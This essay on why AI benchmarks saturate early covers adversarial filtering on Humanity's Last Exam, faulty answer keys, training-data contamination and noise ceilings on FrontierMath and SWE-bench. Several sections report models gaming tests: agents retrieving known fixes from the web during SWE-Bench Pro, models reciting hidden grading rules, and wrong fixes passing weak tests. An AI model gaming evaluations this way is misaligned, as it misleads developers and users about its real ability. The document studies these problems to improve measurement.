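OpenAI has an interest in showing its models at their best, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the same conclusion. With the standard software, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed, though it did better with reasoning turned off (35.2%) than with a little of it. With software that uses OpenAI's own settings, it scored at least 96.7% at every level, even with reasoning turned off. The best of those runs cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the best standard run, so weak elicitation isn't always caused by too small a budget.

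Mixing the setups makes progress look even more abrupt than it was. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many reports, including one from the same outlet, compare Astra's 99.9% with the favourable software to Sol's 7.8% with the standard software.

In other cases the computing budget does matter. The hardest MirrorCode programs have roughly 100,000 lines, and models hadn't finished them using up to about a billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Adamczewski's best guess was that models could finish them with more tokens. But extra computing can also bring diminishing returns, as it did when GPT-5 made repeated attempts at FrontierMath.

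ARC Prize has good reasons to use a plain setup. It wants to compare all developers' models under the same conditions, and it believes that a truly general AI should manage with the notes it chooses to keep. Sol's score of 7.8% was correct for those conditions, but a designer would be wrong to read it as the limit of what the model can do.

### The months before publication

Models improve while designers are still writing questions. On the invented test of 500 questions, the best score rose from 5% to 26% during the nine months of preparation. This really happened with MirrorCode, where models had saturated many of the early tasks before release. On the same podcast, Greg Burnham described a designer starting a benchmark four months before publication, only for the latest model to saturate it on the day it comes out.

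Designers know the lead time in advance, unlike a new method, so they can estimate how much models will improve in nine months and set the difficulty accordingly. Delay alone therefore doesn't explain why people who try to allow for it still set the difficulty too low. But a longer delay does make every error about the pace of progress larger.

AI may also shorten the preparation. Adamczewski guessed that it made his work on benchmarks about twice as fast, though he said he was very uncertain. He also thought that three engineers would have finished MirrorCode much sooner. If AI doubled the pace of model progress and halved the time needed to build a test, models would improve as much during preparation as they did before. But some work is harder to speed up. For FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of unsolved research problems, Burnham said the bottleneck was thinking of suitable problems,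 and AI wasn't yet much help with that.

### Three jumps

A new method can arrive after a designer settles on the questions but before people use them. Burnham counts roughly three such jumps in ability. Around the time of GPT-4, models could suddenly do the easier question-answering and language tests. Reasoning models then saturated some mathematics tests almost at once. Most recently, coding agents began to work well and could do tasks that benchmark makers had included because they seemed hard.

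Wei, who made two widely used benchmarks, had a similar experience in the first of these periods. Models became good at summarising and translating faster than researchers could develop good tests, and the researchers stopped measuring those tasks.

A jump in model capability can make many questions easy at once, because they were often hard for the same reason. A model that has to answer immediately will fail most problems that need a long calculation, whatever their subject. These failures look to a designer like hundreds of separate difficulties, but many of them disappear once a model can write out its working.

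Burnham identified the jumps in hindsight, and they may reflect particular tests more than AI in general. Ho and colleagues' measure of overall capability rose fairly steadily as reasoning models arrived, and GPQA was still a useful benchmark after that jump.

People who expect a jump in performance to continue can overestimate later progress, as respondents to one survey did when they forecast FrontierMath scores after o3's announcement. The survey's median forecast for SWE-bench was also too high, and some respondents had reasoned that its coding tasks would particularly suit reasoning models. Designers can know that new methods will arrive without knowing when the next one will come or which tasks it will affect.

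### A published test attracts effort

Nobody tries to do well on a benchmark until it is published, and then whole teams may. Wei thinks a key job of a research team's leader is to decide which benchmark the team should try to improve on. He also advises benchmark makers to promote their work. He usually offers to run his own benchmarks on other people's models, because they will like and publicise a test on which their model does well, and he recommends persuading managers who can ask their staff to use the benchmark. A designer who follows this advice gains influence but probably shortens the benchmark's useful life.

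SWE-bench Verified became a standard measure in announcements of leading models, according to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Epoch AI adds that Anthropic often listed it first and that some people's job was to raise its score.

Esposito and Zhang have a curve for how well a question separates models, and they multiply it by (1 − z) to include this effect. The exposure z runs from 0 to 1 and rises as developers tune their models to the test or its questions leak. At an exposure of 0.5, even a question of ideal difficulty separates models only half as well. Esposito and Zhang assumed both the curve and this factor rather than estimating them.

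How much developers' effort matters is less clear than the anecdotes suggest. Forecasters expected developers to work hard on SWE-bench Verified, but they still predicted scores that were too high. Epoch AI's writer found the forecasters' arguments broadly right and was puzzled that scores hadn't come closer to 90%. Akhtar and colleagues also found little link between saturation and how often developers reported a benchmark, at least among popular benchmarks. Many benchmarks never attract such effort. Wei's benchmark of medical tissue images, for example, got about 40 citations and little notice outside its field.

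### Which way the errors run

Preparation time, weak trial runs and outside effort all make a benchmark easier in use than it looked in the designer's tests. Designers who ignore these factors will tend to set the difficulty too low, though they can also overcorrect for them, as the SWE-bench Verified forecasters did.

Forecasts become less certain, mainly without leaning too low or too high, when designers judge difficulty by what humans find hard or try to allow for new methods. A visual puzzle that a child could do may defeat models for longer than a research problem, and a breakthrough may take five months or five years. Judging progress in percentage points makes forecasts of scores too low near the bottom of the scale and too high near the top. Designers mostly start near the bottom, so they mostly underestimate progress. Judging by today's failures also makes forecasts too low whenever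 models are improving.

Even designers who judge the pace of progress without bias would, on average, publish tests that are easier than they intended. If models improve at the expected rate during the nine months before the invented test appears, they score about 26% at launch. They score about 13% at half that rate and 62% at twice that rate. The faster case is 36 points above the expected score, while the slower one is only 13 below it, partly because doubling a rate changes it more than halving does, and partly because the S-curve steepens as scores rise from the bottom. If all three rates are equally likely, the average launch score is about 34%, above the intended 26%.

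## What happens when only the questions that models fail are kept?

Designers who want models to score very low at launch often use adversarial filtering. They run current models on a large pool of candidate questions and keep only the ones the models get wrong. A benchmark built this way looks harder than it is, because models sometimes fail questions they would usually get right, and the filter keeps those along with the hard ones.

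Shashwat Goel (2026), in *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, describes the extreme case. A designer tests a leading model on a pool of questions, discards the 70% it solves and publishes the rest, so the model scores 0% at launch. If the model's errors had fallen on questions at random, a new model of the same ability would score 70% on the published test, as it would on the whole pool, even though models had not improved. Goel jokingly calls this independence assumption a "grave sin", since the discarded questions may have been easier. But he argues that even some randomness can make scores rise faster than ability.

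### A pool of easy and hard questions

Suppose a benchmark designer starts with a pool of 1,000 questions. A leading model has a 95% chance of solving each of the 600 easier questions and a 20% chance of solving each of the 400 harder ones, so it solves 650 on average. In one attempt at the whole pool, it fails about 30 of the easier questions and 320 of the harder ones. The designer publishes only those 350 questions and reports that the model scores 0% on them at launch.

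A second model with the same chance of solving each question then takes the published test. On average it solves 28.5 of the 30 easier questions and 64 of the 320 harder ones, for a score of 26%. The first model would score about the same if it tried again.

Now suppose the second model is better by one unit of log-odds on every question. It scores 45% on the published test, 45 points above the launch score, but a model only as able as the first would have gained 26 of those points. On the unfiltered pool, the same improvement would have raised the score from 65% to 75%.

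A short formula connects this example to Goel's. A question that the model solves with probability p passes the filter with probability 1 − p, and an equally able model then solves it with probability p. The expected score on the kept questions is therefore the average of p(1 − p) divided by the average of 1 − p. If μ is the average of p over the pool and v is its variance, this equals

μ − v/(1 − μ).

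Here μ is 0.65 and v is 0.135, which gives 0.26. If every question is equally hard, v is zero and the score on the kept questions equals the score on the whole pool, as in Goel's case. If the model always solves some questions and never solves the others, the formula gives 0%, so the launch score was right. Real pools lie between these extremes. The formula assumes that the two models have the same chances on each question. If they are equally able overall but have different weak spots, the second usually scores higher than the formula predicts.

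Filtering on several attempts removes most of the effect of bad luck. If the designer keeps only questions that the model fails in four independent attempts, practically none of the easier questions and about 164 of the harder ones remain. An equally able model scores 20% on them. More attempts wouldn't lower that score, because in this example the model has the same 20% chance of solving each remaining question. If the model instead solved half of the 400 harder questions 40% of the time and never solved the other half, an equally able model would score 22% after one filtering attempt and 5% after four.

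### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known filtered benchmark is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI launched in January 2025. The launch paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), called it "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". The *Nature* version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), describes it more modestly as an expert-level benchmark.

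Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and people with graduate degrees, wrote the questions and competed for $500,000 in prizes. Contributors had to try each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before submitting it. Questions without images also went to o1-mini and o1-preview. Every model had to fail a question that needed an exact answer, but one model could get a multiple-choice question right, to allow for a lucky guess.

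The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and the models failed about 13,000 questions. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped the contributors improve these questions, and about 6,000 remained as candidates. Organisers and expert reviewers chose the final set from those. The launch paper reports 3,000 questions. The organisers then held a public hunt for errors and removed questions that a web search could easily answer, and the public set has had 2,500 questions since April 2025. The organisers keep a further set private to check whether models have been fitted to the public one.

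The *Nature* paper gives all but the last of these scores:

| Model | Role in the filter | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | used | 2.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | used | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | used | 4.6% |
| o1 | used | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 (text questions only) | not used | 8.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | released later | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | released later | 21.6% |
| GPT-5 | released later | 25.3% |
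| Claude Fable 5 (text questions only) | released later | 55.5% |

The last score comes from Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*, which uses the 2,158 questions without images.

The first four models scored above zero on questions selected because those same models had failed them. The HLE consortium attributes this to inconsistency, since a model that fails a question once may guess it correctly the next time. Some of the score comes from blind guessing, which could earn up to about five points of the total because about 24% of the questions are multiple choice with at least five options. The consortium chose not to filter these questions out more aggressively, and it warned that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

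### How much did the filter distort the scores?

On HLE the distortion was much smaller than in Goel's example. DeepSeek R1 was generally considered about as strong as o1 but, unlike o1, was not used to filter the questions, so it is close to the equally able new model in his argument. It scored 8.5%, half a point more than o1. The two models were scored on slightly different sets of questions, but a large distortion would still have been visible. Claude 4 Sonnet, which was also not a filter model and belonged to a later generation than any of them, scored 7.8%.

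The share of questions that passed the filter also suggests that the models were mostly failing the same questions, and failing them again when retested. About 19% of attempts passed. If six equally able models had failed independently on equally hard questions, each would have needed to solve about 24% of the pool to produce that rate, because 0.76 to the sixth power is 0.19. Each would then have solved about 24% of the kept questions on a second try, but the actual scores were between 3% and 8%. This comparison is rough, because the 70,000 attempts may include several versions of one question, and the human reviewers may have preferred harder questions.

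Failures due to chance therefore explain perhaps eight points of today's scores. The rise from there to 55% has causes other than the filter, and greater ability may not be the only one.

HLE also still distinguishes between leading models. On Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, updated in September 2026, the best model scores 54.8% and the next 46.5%, each with a margin of error of about two points. A filtered benchmark can evidently last, since HLE was still separating the leaders about 20 months after launch, longer than FrontierMath's hardest tier did.

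### Wrong answer keys pass the filter

A question with a wrong answer in the key will almost certainly survive adversarial filtering, because a model that solves it correctly is marked wrong, which makes even an easy question look hard.

Suppose 5% of the 1,000 questions in the example have a wrong answer in the key, spread evenly over the easier and harder ones, and the model never gives those wrong answers. All 50 faulty questions pass the filter, along with about 332 sound ones, so 13% of the published test is faulty. Requiring the model to fail all four filtering attempts removes more of the questions it failed by bad luck, but it leaves only about 156 sound questions, which raises the faulty share to 24%.

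HLE could have acquired a high error rate in the same way, even with careful contributors. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong answer key and the models failed all of those, they would make up 16% of the 13,000 questions that reached the reviewers. The reviewers could remove some of them, but the organisers did not expect them to check every solution in full. Many questions needed rare expertise, and a full check could take a long time.

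The consortium later had students from leading American universities fully solve samples of 200 questions. The students discussed disputed answers with the organisers and the questions' authors until they reached a consensus. After two rounds of this and some repairs, the estimated rate of expert disagreement was 15.4%. On a sample from biology, chemistry and health it was about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question. Disagreement doesn't always mean that the answer key is wrong. The consortium defends using several reviewers because in some cases one of them knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that confirmed the answer. Some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which outsiders can't easily check.

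*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a project at the Chinese company Alibaba, checked all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question and answer, several AI models tried the question up to eight times, and internal reviewers made the final decision. They passed 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Many of the repairs changed only the written explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score.

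The project's test results give a better estimate of how many errors affected scores. GPT-5.2 rose from 33% to 43% on the full set, and from 14% to 52% on the questions whose text or answer had changed. A 38-point gain on those questions would raise the overall score by 10 points only if they made up about a quarter of the set. Most of the other models' results imply a similar share.

After the repairs, those questions were also easier for models than the benchmark as a whole:

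| Model | Full set, after repairs | Repaired questions only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 43% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39% | 48% |
| Qwen3-Max | 38% | 48% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 36% | 47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 29% | 43% |

One would expect this if a faulty key had let easier questions through the filter, but there are other possible explanations. Zhai and colleagues used AI models to help find and propose repairs, which may have pulled the new answers toward the answers models tend to give. The full set also includes the 689 uncertain questions, some of which probably still have wrong answers. Even so, the pattern holds for all seven models, and the difference is ten points or more for three of them.

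Faulty questions also made the models look more overconfident. Models taking HLE give a confidence score with each answer, and those tested at its launch were often highly confident in wrong answers. On the questions that Zhai and colleagues repaired, GPT-5.2's calibration error (the gap between its confidence and its accuracy) fell from 63 to 28, partly because some confident answers that had been marked wrong were correct.

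These errors put a noise ceiling on scores for the original HLE. The ceiling is about 85% if the 15% disagreement rate is a fair estimate of the share of unattainable questions, and about 75% if that share is a quarter. Claude Fable 5's 55.5% would be roughly two thirds to three quarters of the attainable score, so HLE has less headroom than the raw score implies.

### Newer versions of the exam

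The organisers also publish HLE-Rolling, a version that they correct continually. In its September 2026 release, they replaced some easy questions with harder ones from their private set. Scale Labs describes it as a version researchers can move to once models reach the noise ceiling of the original. Correcting the answer keys raises scores and replacing easy questions lowers them, so scores on HLE-Rolling aren't directly comparable with scores on the original. If the organisers judge "easy" by what current models solve, they are also filtering the questions a second time, with the same side effects.

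Artificial Analysis now lists the full HLE as a legacy evaluation. Its main index uses a smaller set, HLE-Diamond, with 500 questions that test reasoning and 500 that test knowledge. The equal split matters because models can fail questions for different reasons. One HLE question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. A model that has never seen this fact can't work it out by thinking longer, but it might solve a hard mathematics problem that way. Mathematics makes up 41% of the full exam, so a model's overall score depends heavily on how many questions of each kind passed the filter.

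### The case for filtering

Filtering removes easy questions. In the worked example, the easier kind falls from 60% of the pool to 9% of the published test after a single attempt. Without a filter, a designer would need to find and check far more questions to get the same number of hard ones. HLE's reviewers had about 13,000 questions to read instead of 70,000, and they still couldn't check every solution.

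Some of the questions that remain are hard for lasting reasons. The models used to filter HLE's questions scored low again on a second try, so their first failures were mostly not accidents, and the next generation of models didn't solve the questions just by being different. Goel accepts hard benchmarks but objects to treating the lowest possible launch score as the goal, because a designer can reach it without knowing why the questions are hard.

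Models can fail the kept questions because of a weakness that soon disappears. This happened on BIG-Bench Hard, where step-by-step reasoning overcame most of the tasks at once. The earlier failures were repeatable, so a filter that gave models a hundred attempts at each task would have kept the tasks too. Repeated sampling filters out questions that models failed by bad luck, but designers can't use it to predict whether the next method will solve the rest.

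### Better ways to filter

The simplest improvement is to filter questions with one set of models and report the launch score of a model outside that set. In the worked example, the designer would publish 26% instead of 0%, and a later model of the same ability would not falsely appear better. The model used for the launch score should be about as strong as the filter models and preferably come from a different developer, because related models are more likely to share weaknesses. The second-best option is to retest the filter models, as HLE's makers did. Retesting reveals accidental failures, but it doesn't identify questions that one model always fails and an equally good rival usually solves.

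The split also makes comparisons between developers fairer. If a designer filters with only one company's model, that model starts at a disadvantage. HLE's launch results covered models from four companies, and the filter used models from three of them. DeepSeek R1, from the fourth company, scored highest, but its lead was too small to support any conclusion.

Repeated sampling helps more if the designer uses it to estimate how often a model solves each question, and doesn't demand failure every time. The table applies several rules to the same pool of 1,000. The scores assume correct keys, and the last column assumes that 5% of the pool has wrong ones:

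| Rule for keeping a question | Questions kept | Score of an equally able model | Share with wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 1,000 | 65% | 5% |
| Failed in one attempt | 350 | 26% | 13% |
| Failed in all four attempts | 164 | 20% | 24% |
| Solved at most once in four attempts | 328 | 20% | 14% |

The last rule keeps twice as many questions as the strict one. Its questions are just as hard, and a much smaller share of them is faulty. The last rule requires nothing extra from the designer, since both rules need the same four attempts.

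The rule can also be too loose to produce a hard test. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark of simple tasks, kept a starting question if any of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. A question that every model solves 98% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of at least one error in those 20 attempts. The finished benchmark adds variants of the starting questions, and the top five models solve between 96% and 98% of it on a single try. The benchmark is meant to measure consistency, and those models average 85.8% when they have to succeed on every run and every variant. A designer who used the same rule to find difficult questions would end up with a test that was already saturated when it was released.

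Someone still has to review the questions that remain after filtering. Goel advises working out how the kept questions differ from the discarded ones, and whether that difference is the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. The kept questions might instead rely on obscure facts, need long calculations, require an awkward answer format or have a wrong answer key. He also suggests trying to raise the score with low-effort methods, such as better prompts, a small trained model or an AI agent told to look for exploits. If a few lines of prompting solve most of the kept questions, those questions were not hard to begin with.

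Designers can find possible errors in the answer key by looking for questions where several models repeatedly and confidently give the same "wrong" answer. An expert should check the key for these questions before anyone counts them as difficult. Zhai and colleagues used strong disagreement between models and the official answer to flag questions for human reviewers, without treating it as proof of an error.

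Checks like these need results for individual questions, which many leaderboards don't show. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Humanity's Last Exam* includes some for HLE, covering 19 models and 1,792 questions, though 61% of the possible results are missing. If a designer publishes the complete record, including the filter models' answers to the discarded questions, others can estimate how much bad luck lowered the launch score.

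## How much of a rising score is greater ability?

A benchmark may saturate early because models improved faster than its designers expected. Esposito and Zhang describe a rival explanation, in which test questions get into training data and scores reflect memory as well as skill. The benchmark then saturates sooner, and progress looks faster than it is. On this reading, designers misjudged the effects of leaks, shortcuts and training aimed at the test more than they misjudged models' ability.

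Harder questions help if models are improving quickly, but they don't help much if the answers leak, because a model can recite the answer to a hard question as easily as to an easy one.

### Test questions in the training data

Contamination, the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in the training data, is usually hard to prove because developers rarely publish that data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes an unusually direct test of four Chinese base models, which continue a text but haven't yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question from a benchmark, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same benchmark word for word, with their answers, none of which were in the prompt.

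Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, including a typo in one of them. It also reproduced 80% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 35% of the main GPQA set. DeepSeek's model reproduced 9% of HumanEval, 1% of GSM8K and none of the main GPQA set. The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, giving no credit for leaked questions. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's model lost 1.5 points and Tencent's lost 1.3.

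ERNIE's loss of 16.6 points probably overstates the effect of the leaks that the researchers detected. They assumed that the model would have failed every leaked question, which cuts its HumanEval score from 100% to 4%, but it could surely have solved some of those problems unaided. However, their method misses leaked questions that a model doesn't recite exactly.

Outsiders can't run this test on most leading models, because the developers don't release the base versions. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for 15 turns to try to make them recall its details. All three (versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) reproduced the original fix or parts of the task text for at least some tasks. OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points this recall added to their scores.

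Another common check is to rephrase the questions and see whether the score falls, but a model can pass this check even when contamination has raised its score. *LeakScale* (2026) created 2,048 new families of database and Python tasks and controlled which ones two models were exposed to. Exposure raised scores on the exact tasks and in all eight measurements that used reformulated versions.

New questions avoid this problem, but they must be as hard as the old ones for the scores to be comparable. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro but zero on DeepSWE, a set of newly written programming tasks released in May 2026. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* presented this as a sign that some models had been doing too well on easier, possibly contaminated tests. But nobody had matched the two sets for difficulty, so DeepSWE's tasks may simply be harder. GPT-5.5's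 70% on DeepSWE is easier to interpret, since the model can't have memorised newly written tasks.

### Training aimed at the test, and shortcuts

Developers can also raise a score without training on the test questions, for instance by training on close imitations of them. Some of what the model learns this way may be useful for other tasks. The usual sign of such training is a score that drops when someone slightly changes the test questions.

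MaxxBench applies this check to 89 DeepSWE tasks by changing their requirements or starting code, along with the tests that grade them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* used MaxxBench and found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The changes may have made the tasks harder, which would explain part of these 13- to 16-point drops. A model released before DeepSWE would be a useful control, because it couldn't have been trained for the original tasks.

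The same researchers found more specific evidence on Terminal-Bench, in which agents do tasks on a command line. They looked for attempts in which a model stated rules that only the hidden grading tests contained. Kimi K3.1 Pro did this on 9 of 63 tasks, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, did it on one. When the researchers prompted the models to list their instructions, the counts rose to 34 of 66 for K3.1 Pro and 6 of 66 for K3. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, and K3.1 Pro listed the exact range of notes that the hidden test allowed for each voice. A musician could roughly guess those ranges, so a single case proves little, but guessing doesn't explain why the newer model stated hidden rules so much more often.

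A shortcut is a way to get the right answer without the ability that the test is meant to measure. On a multiple-choice test, the wrong options may look artificial, so the right one stands out. Goel and his colleagues checked for this by training a very simple classifier on the answer choices alone. Goel reports that at least half of the questions in MMMU Pro, a benchmark meant to require images, can be answered without them. A similar check removed questions from GPQA before publication, which may be one reason that test lasted.

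Shortcuts can stay harmless for a while if current models don't use them. Goel worries that once people start competing on a benchmark, training will lead models to the easiest way to raise the score. His example is PostTrainBench, which gives an agent ten hours to improve a small model and is meant to show whether AI can automate AI research. The two best agents mostly trained the small model on the written reasoning of a stronger one. That raises the score, but a frontier developer has no stronger model to copy.

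### Looking up the answer during the test

Agents with internet access can look up answers they haven't memorized. NIST, the American standards agency that CAISI belongs to, calls this "solution contamination." It is a particular problem for SWE-bench and its successors because the original fixes are public.

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain had an AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-Bench Pro. In 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the known fix, usually from the web and sometimes from the project's stored history. With the history removed and internet access restricted, its score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Jain works for Cursor, which sells a coding tool and promotes its own private benchmark, but the study also reflected badly on Cursor's own model, whose score fell the most, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

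The 63% therefore overstates how much of the score was false. Opus 4.8 solved about 637 tasks and looked up the fix for about 400 of them, but it solved only about 100 fewer when it couldn't look fixes up, so it could evidently have solved most of the 400 itself. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for another leading model, which had copied fixes from GitHub on 351 solved tasks and still solved 237 of them without access to the site.

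Jain's results for three generations of Claude Opus, all at their highest reasoning setting, show what this does to a trend. They come from SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark covering several programming languages:

| Model | Standard access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |
| Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Rise over two generations | 14.8 points | 6.0 points |

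About 60% of the apparent rise disappeared under restricted access. But Opus 4.6 had already reached 76% with almost no help from looking things up, so this kind of contamination explains little of the rise to that level. The share that disappears also depends on the prompt, because models looked for answers more often when Jain told them to keep working without stopping. The GPT models in the study generally had smaller gaps between their restricted and unrestricted scores.

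Newer models don't always cheat more. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports that the violation rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Fable 5, in a comparison of 49 cases. The rate then fell with GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. A benchmark's scores could dip or stall while models were still improving, because a new model had stopped looking up the answers.

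### FrontierMath hid part of the progress

Faults in a test can also make models look weaker than they are, as wrong answer keys did on Humanity's Last Exam and faulty problems did on FrontierMath. The first estimate was that about a third of FrontierMath's problems were faulty, but in June Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported "small but critical errors" in 42%. Earlier human reviews had suggested that only about 5% needed correcting, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's account of the correction.

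One public sample problem had a mistake in the question. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes that several models correctly answered the problem as written, which wasn't the problem its author had intended.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 12 corrected and 7 removed problems among the original 50 in the hardest tier. If all 19 were among the 48 private problems Epoch AI uses for testing, only 29 of those were sound and the old noise ceiling was about 60%. The table compares the share of the sound problems that each system solved with its later score on the corrected set. This assumes that neither system got credit on a faulty problem. The corrected scores come from Digital Applied.

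| System | Old score | As a share of 29 sound problems | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI co-mathematician | 23 of 48 (48%) | 79% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17 of 48 (35%) | 59% | 73% |

For the co-mathematician, adjusting for the ceiling predicts the new score almost exactly. GPT-5.5 scored higher than the adjustment predicts. Its score doubled although the model hadn't changed, and the corrections to the problems can barely account for the whole rise. Even if it had kept its 17 correct answers and solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have solved 29 of the 41 private problems in the new set, or 71%. Part of the rise was probably luck. The new score has a margin of error of about seven points, and runs of the same model vary. In 2025, GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but Epoch AI found they weren't the same six.

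Contamination probably doesn't explain the rapid rise in FrontierMath scores. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4. Its GPT-5 Pro solved three of those 28 over the two runs, and five of the 20 that Epoch AI had held back. If OpenAI had trained on the problems it could see, the model should have done better on those than on the others, though the numbers are small. No other developer had such access, yet Anthropic's Fable 5 led both parts of the corrected benchmark in June.

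### What a 70% ceiling does to the headroom

SWE-bench Verified had both faulty tasks and contamination. OpenAI had experienced programmers review 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve reliably in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Those 82 are 16% of the full 500 tasks, so a model with no inside knowledge might never have scored much above 84%. The record at the time was 80.9%, so most of the apparent 19 points of headroom probably didn't exist.

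Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of them require a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description doesn't specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it had memorized the parameter from a later version of the software. Memorization helps most on faulty tasks like this one, because skill alone isn't enough to pass them. A score well above a carefully measured noise ceiling is therefore a warning sign of contamination.

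OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

If no model could pass a broken task, the noise ceiling would be 70%. A model scoring 70% would then have no headroom, though it would appear to have 30 points. Headroom would be overstated by the same 30 points at lower scores. A model scoring 56% would appear to have 44 points left but would have only 14, and it would already have earned 80% of the attainable score.

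The mistake also makes the benchmark seem likely to last longer than it will. Suppose log-odds rise by one unit every four months. Someone who ignores the 70% ceiling would expect the score to rise from 56% to 95% in about 11 months. With the ceiling, the score would reach 66.5%, which is 95% of the attainable score, in about six months, and would then level off for no obvious reason.

The record on SWE-Bench Pro was already 80.3%, so its real ceiling must have been higher than the count of broken tasks implied, or models must have been finding ways to score above it. Some of the broken tasks were too easy to pass because their tests checked too little. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, this was the main fault OpenAI's reviewers chose most often. That leaves about 25% of tasks with faults that could make correct work fail, which would put the ceiling at about 75%. In a separate audit, *SWE-Bench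 Pro is even worse*, a programmer judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable, which would put the ceiling between 76% and 85%. Models could also score above the ceiling by guessing what a test required, remembering the fix or looking it up.

### Repairing the test

Dan and colleagues tried to fix both problems. They repaired or dropped 480 of the 731 tasks, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the review. Before they released a corrected instruction, an engineer who hadn't seen the original had to solve the task from the new text alone. During the test, agents could connect only to the model that ran them, so they could no longer look up fixes.

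Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, even though closing the leaks should have lowered scores. In one of the original tasks, a program had to list installed applications, and the hidden test required the name "Sample" where the instructions led agents to write "Sample.app". Once the instructions mentioned the difference, all five systems the researchers tried solved the task, which none had solved before. The researchers describe 27 such repairs. Every earlier setup had failed on 18 of those tasks, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of them.

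The 99.4% may still be too high. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out memorisation during training, because the original fixes are older than the models. Some of the tests are also weak. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports wrong fixes that pass the tests on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the repaired benchmark. One of them just contains a table of the 16 queries the test uses. This doesn't show that Opus 5 submitted any wrong fixes.

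There is evidence that wrong solutions passed the tests on SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-ABS* (2026) introduced stricter tests for half of the benchmark's tasks and rejected about a fifth of the fixes that had previously counted as correct. The five best agents lost 14.6 points on average. Stricter tests can also reject correct fixes, which was OpenAI's main complaint about the original tests. Weak tests inflate scores, but they make progress look faster only if newer models pass with wrong fixes more often than older ones.

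### Does a high score mean a useful model?

People can learn less than they hoped even from a fair test. On Epoch AI's podcast, Tom Adamczewski said that in 2020 he would have expected an AI that could answer questions like GPQA's to have much larger effects on the economy and society than had appeared by the time models scored about 50%. He attributed this partly to his own naivety, but he also sees a pattern in which designers try to capture a broad ability, models do well on the test, and the models prove less useful in practice than expected. He suspects that long, messy work may be inherently hard to turn into a benchmark.

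Greg Burnham thinks people expected too much of GPQA. In his view, a model that does well on it will also do well on other self-contained graduate-level science questions, unless it was trained on the test itself. GPQA was never designed to measure how much that helps a working scientist.

They disagreed in the same way about GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of a wide range of professional digital tasks. Adamczewski said that OpenAI had hoped it would be an early indicator of automation, but that productivity statistics didn't seem to match its scores. Burnham replied that in GDPval a model gets all the documents it needs and has to produce a single piece of work. He said a high score is good evidence that people can delegate such tasks, as he had found himself, but that most jobs involve much more.

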